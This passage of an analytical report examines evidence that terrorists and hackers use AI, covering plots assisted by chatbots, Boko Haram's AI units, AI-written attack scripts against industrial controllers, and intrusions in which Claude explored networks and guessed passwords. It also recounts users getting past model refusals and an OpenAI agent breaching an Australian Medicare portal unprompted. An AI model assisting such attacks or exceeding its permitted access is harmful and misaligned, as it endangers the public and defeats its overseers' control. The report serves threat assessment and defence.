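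Police in France arrested a 17-year-old over plans for terrorist attacks. According to the OECD's *French Teen Used ChatGPT to Plan Terrorist Attacks* (2025), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, he and his lawyer confirmed that ChatGPT had influenced both his radicalisation and his planning. An admission is usually strong evidence, but a defendant benefits from shifting some of the blame to ChatGPT, so his account is more convincing about whether he used it than about how much it changed him.

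The table sets these cases beside others that *Beyond Misuse*, ICCT and ASIS International mention.

| Case | What happened | Reported use of AI | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, December 2021 | Police arrested an armed man | Talked about his plan with a chatbot companion | Criminal conviction |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Vehicle explosion killed the attacker | Sought guidance on explosives and evading police | Investigation logs |
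| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Boy stabbed three girls | Worked on a manifesto and plan | Allegation and researchers' analysis |
| Palm Springs, California, May 2025 | Bomb struck a fertility clinic | Researched explosives | Federal investigators |
| Israel, May 2025 | Planned knife attack on a police station | Help with the plot | Allegation |
| Long Island, New York, June 2025 | Police arrested a suspect | Help in building seven explosive devices | Allegation |
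| Sarthe, France, 2025 | Police arrested a 17-year-old | Researched attacks and explosives | Suspect and his lawyer |
| New Delhi, November 2025 | Car explosion killed several people | Researched how to build a device | Charge sheet |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | Mass shooting | Alleged help from ChatGPT | Lawsuit by a victim's family |
| Montreal, Canada, August 2026 | Police arrested a teenager over a school attack plot | Possible help with planning | Police |

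Half of these plots ended in an attack, but that share isn't a success rate, because these are only the cases that attracted attention, and attacks attract more attention than arrests. Some of the claims may never be fully tested. For instance, both suspects in the Palm Springs bombing have died, so no criminal trial of either man will examine what the chatbot contributed.

None of the ten plots involved a CBRN weapon or an attack on a power grid. *Beyond Misuse* says it remains unclear whether AI gave attackers in the recent cases abilities they would otherwise have lacked, or was just another research tool. The Long Island case could help answer that question if the evidence shows that the suspect had tried to build such devices without AI and failed. Conversation logs would be much stronger evidence if they showed a plotter reporting a problem, getting advice and then solving it than if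 they showed only general questions.

### Propaganda and radicalisation

Extremists' use of AI for propaganda is much better documented than their use of it for attacks, because they publish their propaganda. *Beyond Misuse* describes an archive of more than 5,000 pieces of extremist content made with AI. It shows supporters of the Islamic State sharing guides to AI tools and using speech recognition to turn their leaders' messages into text in several languages. Other researchers studied 286 pro-Islamic State images made or improved with AI, and judged that 22 percent were designed to get past automatic moderation. Researchers also found far-right Telegram channels with about 8,000 AI images, many of them racist or glorifying Nazism.

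AI helps extremist groups mainly by lowering their costs. CSIS points out that they used to need printing presses, translators and media teams. After an attack in Bamiyan, Afghanistan, in May 2024, an AI-generated newsreader presented a report on it. Police cannot trace a real presenter through the face or voice of an AI-generated one.

*Beyond Misuse* cites an experiment with more than 8,000 participants in which propaganda written by AI was about as persuasive as propaganda written by professionals, and more persuasive once a person had selected and edited it. But recruiting a fighter takes much more than changing a reader's opinion. CSIS notes that most terrorist propaganda fails, that many people who see it reject it, and that large social media companies have far more AI expertise than the groups they are trying to keep out.

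False content may do most harm in the hours after an attack, when rumours spread faster than facts and a fake video could set off riots or revenge attacks. Crowds can also spread false claims without AI. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, amateur investigators online wrongly named a student as a suspect, and the claim spread to traditional media. AI adds convincing pictures and greater volume to such rumours.

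Propaganda matters to the predicted disasters from AI misuse mainly because it could increase the number of attempts. According to CSIS, the most socially significant effect comes from chatbots that act as mentors and validate a lonely person's grievances over a long period. Chail's case fits that description, although his chatbot was a commercial companion rather than one built by a terrorist group.

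### The interviews with former Boko Haram members

Police can recover chat logs from individual plotters, but rarely from armed groups in remote areas. Until recently, researchers learned about these groups' use of AI mostly from online forums and messaging channels, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Researchers can easily find propaganda this way, but they miss what happens in the groups' camps.

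Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, had studied Boko Haram, a jihadist movement based in Nigeria, for almost a decade. She held 57 face-to-face interviews in the country's north-east with 27 former members who had been in the camps, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees came from both of the movement's rival factions, JAS and Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with the Islamic State.

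Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024, closer to the period the members were describing. The difference matters because AI models were far weaker then than they are today.

The former members said the group consulted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek at every stage of an operation. Before an attack, the models helped identify captured military equipment, fix weapons and improve explosives. During the fighting, they gave advice on changing tactics, and afterwards they helped commanders work out what had gone wrong. The models sometimes refused, but trained users could often get help anyway.

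Both factions reportedly set up special AI units. Ordinary fighters passed their questions to commanders or to the unit, which consulted the models and sent back answers. The units also managed paid subscriptions. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign jihadists came to the camps to train selected commanders, and one ISWAP session had about 30 to 50 participants. Juelich, quoted in ADF Magazine, called the practice "institutionalized". A group organised this way could keep its knowledge of AI when a trained member died. The Islamic State's vehicle bombs, by contrast, got worse as it lost engineers in Mosul.

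The former members said the main gains were bigger explosions and better use of fighters. One recalled that the group had sent 200 men into an operation and lost 60. With AI's help, he said, it learned that sending 20 sometimes makes more sense. At the same 30 percent casualty rate, a force of 20 would lose six. Losing 54 fewer fighters could help the group last longer, but his account is not evidence that it killed more people. The advice was new to the group, but armies have long known the value of small, coordinated units.

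Bigger explosions are more directly relevant to lethality and easier to check. Bomb-disposal teams could compare fragments and craters from before and after the training sessions. Without that comparison, the claim depends on the memory of people who may have seen only a few of the explosions. Size is also an imperfect measure of harm, since a large bomb away from people can do less harm than a small one in a crowd.

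The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that ISWAP also used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen men died in training, and eight made the jump. Commanders who trust a chatbot too much can waste lives on its advice, as Aum Shinrikyo wasted years on biological agents that its own tests had shown to be harmless. ISWAP also seems to have been willing to keep experimenting after heavy losses, and a group like that may eventually find something that works.

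Repeated interviews help a researcher check whether a person's story is consistent, but the 57 interviews were with only 27 people, some of whom may have attended the same training sessions. Since the leaders restricted access, some accounts are probably second-hand. Former members might exaggerate to seem important or to please an interviewer they had come to trust. They might also mistakenly credit AI with improvements that came from the foreign trainers or from practice.

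According to HSToday, Juelich's study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible, or assess the newest safeguards. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the study's interviews backed up what his own research had begun to find. There is fairly good evidence that the group used AI in its operations, because many details would have to be false for this to be wrong, but much weaker evidence that AI made the group deadlier.

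Some of the former members interviewed said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons in the past, and some were open to them. Juelich calls the group's use of AI "conventional" but treats these statements as a warning. Being open to such weapons is very far from having a programme to build them. Still, most terrorist groups have shown little interest in them, so an exception that already has AI units and foreign trainers deserves attention.

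### Drones

Terrorists' use of drones is well established, but AI's part in it is small so far. CSIS reports that Lashkar-e-Taiba, a group based in Pakistan, used a drone in 2023 to drop one of its members into Punjab. Acts Social's *Digital Shadows* describes an attempted attack in Nigeria, in which ISWAP sent four drones carrying grenades against a military base in Borno state. It was the group's first direct attack with drones, rather than just surveillance. A human pilot could carry out either operation without AI.

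AI can advise the people carrying out a drone attack, or it can run on the drone itself and recognise targets. The evidence for the first use comes from Juelich's interviews. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* says that fighters asked AI how to improve the explosives their drones carried. Such advice could make each drone more dangerous, but a person would still have to fly it.

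A drone that finds its own target would be a larger change, because one person could launch many at once and jamming the radio link would no longer stop them. CSIS thinks terrorists could build this ability from widely available software. Its examples of AI already used in drone warfare come from Ukraine, where two states are fighting and manufacturers constantly improve their designs. Terrorists have often acquired drones after armies and companies made them cheap, so the war may affect what terrorists can do next more than any advice from a chatbot.

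### What terrorism scholars disagree about

Sceptics think AI is changing terrorism gradually. CSIS expects its effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", partly because terrorists prefer weapons they know will work. Untrained attackers also tend to fail because they panic or make practical mistakes, and AI can't remove those problems. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) describes relatively slow adoption, with extremists mostly using AI to improve what they were already doing.

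Past experience partly supports the sceptics. Terrorists took up television and social media early, because terrorism depends on publicity, but they have been slower to change their weapons. Officials have also overestimated the threat from new technology before, as when fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Such mistakes divert money and attention from stopping ordinary attacks.

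Juelich argues that others have badly underestimated how widely terrorists use AI and what they use it for. Researchers who look mainly at what groups post online will find propaganda and conclude that AI is a propaganda tool. In her interviews, she found that terrorists use AI for planning, weapons work and training. Her findings seriously challenge older claims that terrorists were slow to adopt AI, and they weaken Wells' conclusion in particular, since he published it before her study. They don't contradict the claim that AI has not created new kinds of attack.

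The two sides are closer than the headlines suggest, because AI could have made one insurgent group deadlier and still not transform terrorism. CSIS says that small improvements matter where a capable group already carries out many attacks, a description that fits Boko Haram. Daniel Byman, who co-wrote the CSIS brief, also wrote in an editor's note that Juelich's December article in Lawfare details how Boko Haram used AI to "make itself more deadly".

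A gradual gain from AI can still be serious. A hypothetical group that carries out 100 attacks a year and kills four people in each causes 400 deaths. If AI makes every attack 10 percent deadlier, another 40 people die each year, though no single attack looks unusual. The same gain would add an average of 0.4 deaths to a lone attacker's only attempt if it would otherwise kill four people. AI can therefore lead to many more deaths without giving attackers a new capability, and a scholar who looks for unprecedented attacks would miss this increase.

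*Beyond Misuse* describes a position between the two, which it calls the "capability floor". On this view, the danger for now is that AI lowers the minimum skill needed to carry out an effective attack, rather than that it enables a catastrophe. The idea fits the teenagers in the table better than Boko Haram, which already had experienced fighters. Researchers could test it, because if the floor is falling, more attacks by people without training or accomplices should succeed, and fewer of their bombs should fail to go off.

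The remaining dispute is mostly about what would have happened without AI. Boko Haram had foreign trainers, captured weapons and years of experience, all of which could have improved its attacks. The New Delhi suspects had YouTube as another source of information. The Las Vegas attacker had army training, so his case can't settle the question. Scholars would learn more from comparing Boko Haram units that had access to AI with similar units that didn't than from further examples of terrorists using chatbots, although the comparison would be very hard to carry out.

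Sceptics judge AI by what terrorists have done with it, and most of that involved models from 2025 or earlier. Even Broekaert and Clarke, who are wary of alarm about new technology, recall that extremists recruited through social media for years before the platforms hired teams to stop them. Evidence of harm from the models of late 2026 may take as long to appear, because people have to learn to use them, carry out a plot and come to the attention of investigators.

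### Why arrests are a misleading sample

Much of the evidence about plotters comes from people the police caught, who may be less competent than the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 plotters use chatbots and 20 of them get real help. If police catch 2 of those 20 and 40 of the other 80, about 5 percent of the caught plotters will have had real help, compared with 20 percent of all 100.

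| | Police catch | Police miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plotters whom AI helped | 2 | 18 |
| Plotters whom AI did not help | 40 | 40 |
| Share whom AI helped | 5 percent | 31 percent |

An investigator who studied only arrested plotters would find that AI had helped one in 20. Among those still free, it would have helped almost one in three. The real figures could be very different, but arrests will understate how often AI helps plotters whenever good advice also helps them avoid arrest.

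Successful attacks partly correct the bias, because police investigate them thoroughly and can often search the attacker's devices. Five of the plots in the table came to light that way. Even then, the role of AI can stay hidden. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) found that in nearly all of a group of violent incidents from 2025 and 2026, the usual methods of detecting extremists could not have picked up the use of AI. Police watch forums, intercept messages and talk to informants, but a private conversation with a chatbot involves no other person who might report it.

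Other biases exaggerate AI's importance. Chatbots attract news coverage, so police and reporters may mention a single trivial question to a chatbot and leave out the hours the suspect spent on search engines. Using a chatbot can also lead to a suspect's arrest, if the developer notices the conversation and calls the police. The plot would still appear in a list of AI-assisted terrorism, even though the use of AI made it less likely to succeed.

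AI companies could fill some of these gaps. They can see how many users ask for help with violence, how often safeguards block them, and what they ask next, including users unknown to the police. If companies regularly published anonymous totals, researchers would have a less biased sample than arrests provide. The totals would still leave out open-weight models run on private computers, which a careful plotter might use.

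### AI as a cause of grievance

AI may also provoke violence from people who don't use it. *Beyond Misuse* argues that AI creates grievances by displacing workers, strengthening state surveillance and weakening communities. When someone loses a job or a benefit payment because of an automated system, often no identifiable person made the decision, which the article calls the "accountability gap". Anger may turn towards visible targets such as company executives, local politicians, data centres and power substations. In April 2026 a 20-year-old allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Four days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres under his doormat.

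Two incidents are too few to establish a trend, and *Beyond Misuse* presents its argument as a theory, not a forecast. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* says it may be too early to speak of an organised movement, but not too early to speak of an emerging grievance. Violence motivated by this grievance falls outside the definition of misuse, and a chatbot's safeguards would not prevent it. Heavy policing of AI's critics could make it more likely. *Beyond Misuse* finds that similar grievances have turned violent when people felt real harm and saw no legitimate way to object.

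## Recorded use of AI in attacks on utilities and networks

Most of the violent plotters who used AI asked it for advice. In an attack on a computer network, a model can also write the attack code and run it. In July 2026 attackers disrupted water systems in about 100 American municipalities and shut down a small British power plant, but no public evidence shows that they used AI. The best-documented use of AI against a utility was at a Mexican water company, where the attacker failed to reach the equipment.

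### The attacks on American water systems

One Monday in late July, the pump at the water treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, stopped working. As McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, the city asked its roughly 1,700 residents to save water while they drew on a backup tank. Workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by running the pump manually.

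Attackers struck more than 30 water systems in Minnesota that week. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, says utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents by 30 July. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, a commentary by Nikita Shah, later put the count at 12 states and 100 municipalities. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told McLaughlin he could not recall an attack that had disrupted so many targets at once.

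The attackers locked operators out of programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run pumps and valves. If a controller only monitored equipment, staff temporarily lost that monitoring, but if it ran a pump, the pump could stop. The FBI received reports of lost pressure and flooding. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, so officials in some places told residents to boil their water, and the town of Maple Plain briefly declared an emergency.

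Most of the damage was slight. CSIS also mapped the publicly known attacks, and its figures, given in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026), add up to 55 attacks in nine states. CSIS graded all of them low or medium-low except one in Georgia, where attackers shut down a pump station and the water pressure fell. None of the published accounts mentions a death or an illness. Shah credits the local staff, who switched quickly to manual control and backup supplies.

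US officials suspect Iran, which had been fighting the United States for five months. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that intelligence agencies judged within days that Iran was probably responsible but had not reached a definite conclusion. An anonymous expert told McLaughlin that intelligence linked the attacks to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. McLaughlin reported on 12 August that no Iranian group had claimed responsibility, but Shah writes that a group with suspected ties to the Revolutionary Guard did. A claim would be weak evidence in any case, because Iranian hackers often publicise attacks and exaggerate or make up their effects. Shah doubts that Iran's leaders ordered the attacks, because the war had damaged their communications and mid-ranking operators may have acted on their own.

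The case that the attackers used AI is much weaker than the case against Iran. The FBI and EPA did not mention AI in their notice, and neither did CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, in an alert it sent the same day. The attackers had little need for AI, because they went after controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, including some that still had the manufacturer's password. Many of the controllers had no firewall, according to *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026). A moderately skilled hacker could have got into such devices years ago, and ordinary software can repeat a simple action at hundreds of sites.

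Small Wars Journal suggests that the attackers may have concentrated on Minnesota because it was prominent in the year's elections. The reason may instead be technical. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar networks, which outside firms had set up. If one firm served many small towns, whatever worked in one town would have worked in the others. The Polish wind and solar farms that hackers struck in December 2025 were also alike and easy to attack in bulk.

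### The British power plant

A cyberattack shut down a British power plant for four days in July. The Telegraph made the attack public on 22 August and blamed hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime. The government has confirmed the incident but has not formally blamed anyone, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*.

The energy department called the plant a "small-scale energy generator" and said the wider system had never been at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* points out that people would have noticed the loss of a major plant straight away. Ministers still briefed the heads of energy companies on protecting their sites, according to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs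 after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*.

The hackers in Britain stopped one small generator for four days, and other power stations made up the difference. That duration isn't directly comparable to the six hours or so that Ukrainian customers went without power after hackers cut them off in 2015.

There is little evidence about who was responsible, and no public evidence that AI was used. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, an industrial security company, has medium confidence that the same attacker carried out the British and American attacks. He told Sabin (2026) that the type of plant and the devices the hackers got into were still unknown. Sabin's article, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, covers the British plant but contains no evidence that AI played a part there.

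### AI-written scripts for industrial controllers

On 19 August, five American agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, published the clearest official statement that attackers use AI against industrial equipment (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026). Their joint advisory describes attackers who used AI to write scripts (short programs) for breaking into one manufacturer's controllers, and who disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring software. The attackers searched the internet for controllers that were out of date or badly protected, mostly in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. The agencies did not name the attackers.

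The agencies infer from this that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to make working tools for such attacks. They also think it helps attackers adapt when defenders respond. They judge that the activity was probably reconnaissance, meant to refine the attackers' methods on particular controllers and prepare for later disruption. The advisory lists possible damage but reports no actual damage.

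The existence of the scripts is the most reliable finding, since investigators can examine them, although the advisory doesn't explain how the agencies recognised AI's work in them. The claim about expertise and time is plausible but isn't backed by a measurement. The scripts relied on published software and known weaknesses, so a competent programmer could have written them without AI, only more slowly. The attackers' purpose is the hardest to establish, because reading a controller's settings to steal industrial secrets looks much like reading them to plan sabotage.

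The manufacturer told reporters that it had not seen more attacks or any unknown flaws in its products, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). An official at two industry groups that share information about threats had not heard from members about specific attacks either. These statements are consistent with what the agencies said, because reconnaissance doesn't disrupt equipment and a victim may never notice it.

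The scripts do not prove that AI played a role in the July water attacks. When the FBI and EPA published their notice, the FBI had seen the July attacks only on another manufacturer's controllers. TechCentral.ie reports that it was unclear whether the same groups were behind both.

Security experts mostly agree with the agencies about the direction of the change. Mueller told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain a controller or study its manuals before attacking it. They can now use a model to understand the manual. If understanding the machinery is the main obstacle in industrial attacks, as Help Net Security argued, this help matters more than faster coding. Diana Kelley of Noma Security said the weaknesses themselves "already exist".

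### A Mexican water company

The agencies published almost nothing about how the unnamed attackers worked. Much more is known about an intrusion in Monterrey, Mexico, because researchers at the company Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files. At their request, Dragos analysed the part that concerned the city's water and drainage company and published its account in *AI in the Breach*.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government bodies and stole a lot of official and personal data. Dragos studied more than 350 files, most of them attack scripts written by AI. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan much of the intrusion and to write and correct the software, and used OpenAI's GPT models to sort the stolen data. Claude produced some tools in hours that would once have taken days or weeks.

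In January the attacker got into the water company's office network and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that connected the offices to the industrial equipment and identified it as a valuable target without anyone pointing it out. Claude read the supplier's documentation and tried to log in with a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the equipment.

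This case comes closer than the advisory to showing uplift. The attacker had not set out to find industrial equipment and showed no knowledge of it, so the model supplied an idea as well as labour. A skilled human would probably have spotted the server too, but more slowly. A password that automated guessing couldn't find was enough to stop the attack at that point. Even with the right password, the attacker would have had to learn how the pumps and valves worked before doing any deliberate harm.

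Dragos concludes that current models give attackers no new abilities against industrial systems but make those systems easier to find. It had not observed AI attacking infrastructure by itself. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in advising utilities that they need such monitoring. Its scepticism about autonomous attacks is more convincing because it does not serve that interest. WaterISAC, which shares security information among American water companies, takes a similar view in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*. It adds that more people could now attack industrial systems and that defenders have less time between the first break-in and an attempt to attack them.

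The Monterrey attacker used the models available in January 2026. In the British government's tests, no model completed a simulated attack on an industrial plant until May. A similar intruder with a model from late 2026 might get further, at least against a company with weaker passwords.

### Intrusions that AI mostly carried out

AI developers have published most of the other evidence. The best-known report, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state. In September 2025 Anthropic found the group using Claude to break into about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The human operators chose the targets and built a system to direct the model. Claude explored the victims' networks, wrote attack code, collected passwords and sorted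 the stolen data by value.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation. If those percentages refer to working time, the range is wider than it looks:

human work left = 1 − share of the work that AI does

If AI does 80 percent of the work, people do a fifth of it, so a team could run five operations in the time it used to spend on one. At 90 percent, it could run ten. The work left to people may be the most demanding part, since it included building the system.

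The attackers succeeded in only "a small number of cases". Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, and Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group worked against dozens of organisations at once, which makes this the closest real event to what van der Merwe thinks a catastrophic attack on the grid would need. But the group wanted information, and it got into only a few of its targets before Anthropic discovered it, while a group planning a blackout would need to get into nearly all of its targets.

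Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users now differ from the rest in "orchestration" rather than technical skill. The finding fits van der Merwe's view of what limits attacks on the grid. It also suggests that a model good at running other agents would matter more than one that writes slightly better code.

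In May 2026 Google reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop code for exploiting a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attacker planned to use the code widely, but *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says Google may have stopped the attack by finding the code first. A worm needs this sort of code, although nothing suggests that this example approached Halstead and Righetti's "elite exploit".

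Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reports that in one, a Russian-aligned group ran a spying campaign against more than 20 organisations, and in another, a group of Chinese undergraduates produced attack code. According to CyberScoop, AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. The undergraduates illustrate this if their code was as good as a state's. But states also have money, patience, spies and protection from arrest, which AI does not give criminals.

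In November, Google found a more automated system on a server that an unidentified operator had left exposed. The program took newly published security fixes, identified the flaws they repaired, wrote code to exploit those flaws and attacked live websites. It ran without human help once the operator had chosen the targets. The victims were mainly French media, entertainment and education sites, according to YAC News' *AI now hacks on its own* (2026). Google called it the first fully automated system of its kind it had seen in use. Two months earlier, Google had recorded only partly automated attacks.

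The same article describes an FBI alert from 13 November about an AI tool for authorised security testing that criminals and state-aligned groups had used against banks and other organisations in ten sectors. Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining extensive control of its network in under three hours.

| Attack | Targets | AI's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state, September 2025 | About 30 companies and agencies | 80 to 90 percent of the work | A few successful break-ins |
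| Unknown attacker in Mexico, December 2025 to February 2026 | Several government bodies and a water company | Much of the technical work | Large theft of data; no access to water equipment |
| Attack that Google reported in May 2026 | Unnamed, on a wide scale | Probably helped to develop the attack code | Google may have prevented it |
| Automated system that Google reported in November 2026 | Mainly French websites | Every step after a person chose the targets | Stolen data on the operator's server |

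AI's share of the work in these attacks rose in just over a year, but the type of damage hardly changed. The attackers obtained only data, which may have been all they wanted.

### Companies that report on themselves

Outside researchers were far more cautious than Anthropic about its 2025 report. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) collected some of their objections, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* describes scepticism about the percentage. Outsiders can't recalculate the percentage without the conversation logs, which Anthropic holds. Anthropic first wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

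Anthropic also stands to gain from the report, because it sells models to security teams and presented the report partly as a reason for them to use AI in defence. But disclosing that spies used its product against 30 organisations could hurt its reputation. Because these motives conflict, neither is a good reason to dismiss the report, though they are reasons to trust its account of the basic events more than its percentages.

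The selection of cases in developers' reports is a bigger problem than dishonesty. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable ones, according to an Associated Press story on the website of WDBO, a Florida radio station. Such cases can show what is possible but not how often it happens. Developers also know only about the attackers they catch using their own models, and the system that Google found in November used some locally hosted models alongside commercial ones.

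Investigators made that discovery and the Mexican one from the attackers' own files or server rather than from a developer's records, which partly answers the critics. Both discoveries support Anthropic's general claim that AI can now do most of the technical work in an intrusion, but they don't confirm its figure for the 2025 campaign.

### A breach with no attacker behind it

An AI agent can also break into a system without a malicious user. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an online data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In November, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the government did not hear about the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

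The breach is a real example of an agent not following instructions, a concern of the United Nations panel. It was minor by the measures that define a catastrophe, and it doesn't meet the definition of misuse because nobody set out to do harm. AI models also reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer.

The Australian government waited about three months to find out whether an agent was responsible. That delay is more troubling than the damage, because a water company whose controls behaved strangely would want to know within minutes. Monitoring for hostile requests would not catch such an agent, but strong passwords and separate networks work against an intruder whatever its purpose, so they protect a utility's controllers from a stray AI agent as well as from Iranian hackers.

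### How the harm compares with the predictions

No recorded attack known to have involved AI has come close to the predicted disasters. Even the July water attacks, in which AI's role is unproven, fell far short. To reach $1 billion, California's threshold for property damage, the attackers would have had to cause an average of $10 million in damage across 100 municipalities. In a town of Braham's size, that would be nearly $6,000 per resident for an interruption of a couple of hours. The attackers disrupted fewer than one in a thousand of the more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems in the United States.

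The number of systems an attacker reaches is only one part of the harm:

total disruption = systems reached × people served by each × hours until staff restore service

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers shut down 100 water systems serving 5,000 people each, and that staff restore the water in three hours. That is 1.5 million person-hours of disruption. If AI let the attackers reach ten times as many systems, the total would be 15 million. If they reached only 100 but staff needed three days to restore the water, it would be 36 million. Being able to run pumps by hand can therefore reduce disruption more than a large cut in the number of attacks, and it doesn't depend on how good the attacker's AI is. Even 1,000 systems without water for three days would add up to 360 million person-hours, about a fiftieth of the disruption in van der Merwe's $100 billion blackout.

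Attackers could reach so many utilities because basic security was poor. CISA warned that some controllers were online through mobile modems that suppliers or contractors had installed without any record, so operators may not have known they were exposed. Old controllers are also hard to update. Mike Searight, a former technology chief for the city of Waco, Texas, told McLaughlin that the manufacturer has to certify a fix first, and that sometimes no fix exists. Sabin recounts that the EPA tried to require basic precautions under President Biden but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. Some operators avoid the problem by staying offline, including Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, who thinks securing a connected system would cost too much.

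AI helps attackers most when they don't know what a device does, so it adds the most risk while many controllers are easy to reach and hard for outsiders to understand. Utilities can remove much of that risk by disconnecting the controllers, which costs far less than replacing them. YAC News reports that human attackers in Europe also relied on exposed systems, along with weak passwords and purpose-built software, in recent sabotage of a dam, energy plants and supermarket refrigeration.

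Small Wars Journal sets out two readings of the water attacks. Iran may have been showing what it could do while holding back, in which case the limited damage so far is a poor guide to what would happen if it stopped holding back. Or it may have done about as much as it was able to. Shah leans towards a third reading, that the attackers took whatever was easiest because they mainly wanted to frighten the public.

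The July attacks also reveal little about patient attackers. American officials have warned for years that Volt Typhoon, a group they link to China, hides inside American infrastructure so that it could cause disruption during a conflict, for instance over Taiwan. If such a group were already inside a network, it might keep its access even after the operator changed the passwords. Finding it would take monitoring that most industrial networks lack.

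## What experts and forecasters expect

AI has not yet helped anyone cause a catastrophe, so nobody can estimate the odds of one by counting past cases. The attacks on American water systems help somewhat in predicting similar attacks, but are almost no use in predicting an engineered epidemic. Governments and companies still have to decide how much to spend on prevention, so they rely on the judgement of experts and of people who have predicted other events well.

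### How people make the forecasts

In an ordinary survey, each person answers alone and the researchers report the median or average. A Delphi study repeats the survey over several rounds, and participants can revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. The reasons are anonymous, so a participant's fame gives them no extra weight.

Forecasting tournaments include superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, as well as subject experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament with 170 participants, half from each group. They made forecasts alone, discussed them online in separate groups of experts and superforecasters, and could then change them. The paper treats the results as the best available estimates of future biological catastrophes, even though experts and superforecasters disagreed substantially.

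In an expert synthesis, specialists review the published research and describe how strong it is, often without giving a probability.

### The risk of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, ran the main study of AI and epidemics. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked participants to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI gained particular abilities. The participants were 46 experts in biosecurity or biology, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters (FRI, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*).

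| Situation | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition attached | 0.3 percent |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5 percent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25 percent |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4 percent |

Together, the safeguards in the last row remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI adds. Under them, AI companies make their models' protections hard to get round, the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders, and the most capable models are closed. Developers of open-weight models don't meet the last condition, so the 0.4 percent applies to a world with stronger protections than today's.

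Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. This mistake also affects the 0.3 percent, because an estimate with no condition attached already includes the chance that AI gains the ability:

overall risk = (chance AI gains the ability × risk if it does) + (chance it doesn't × risk if it doesn't)

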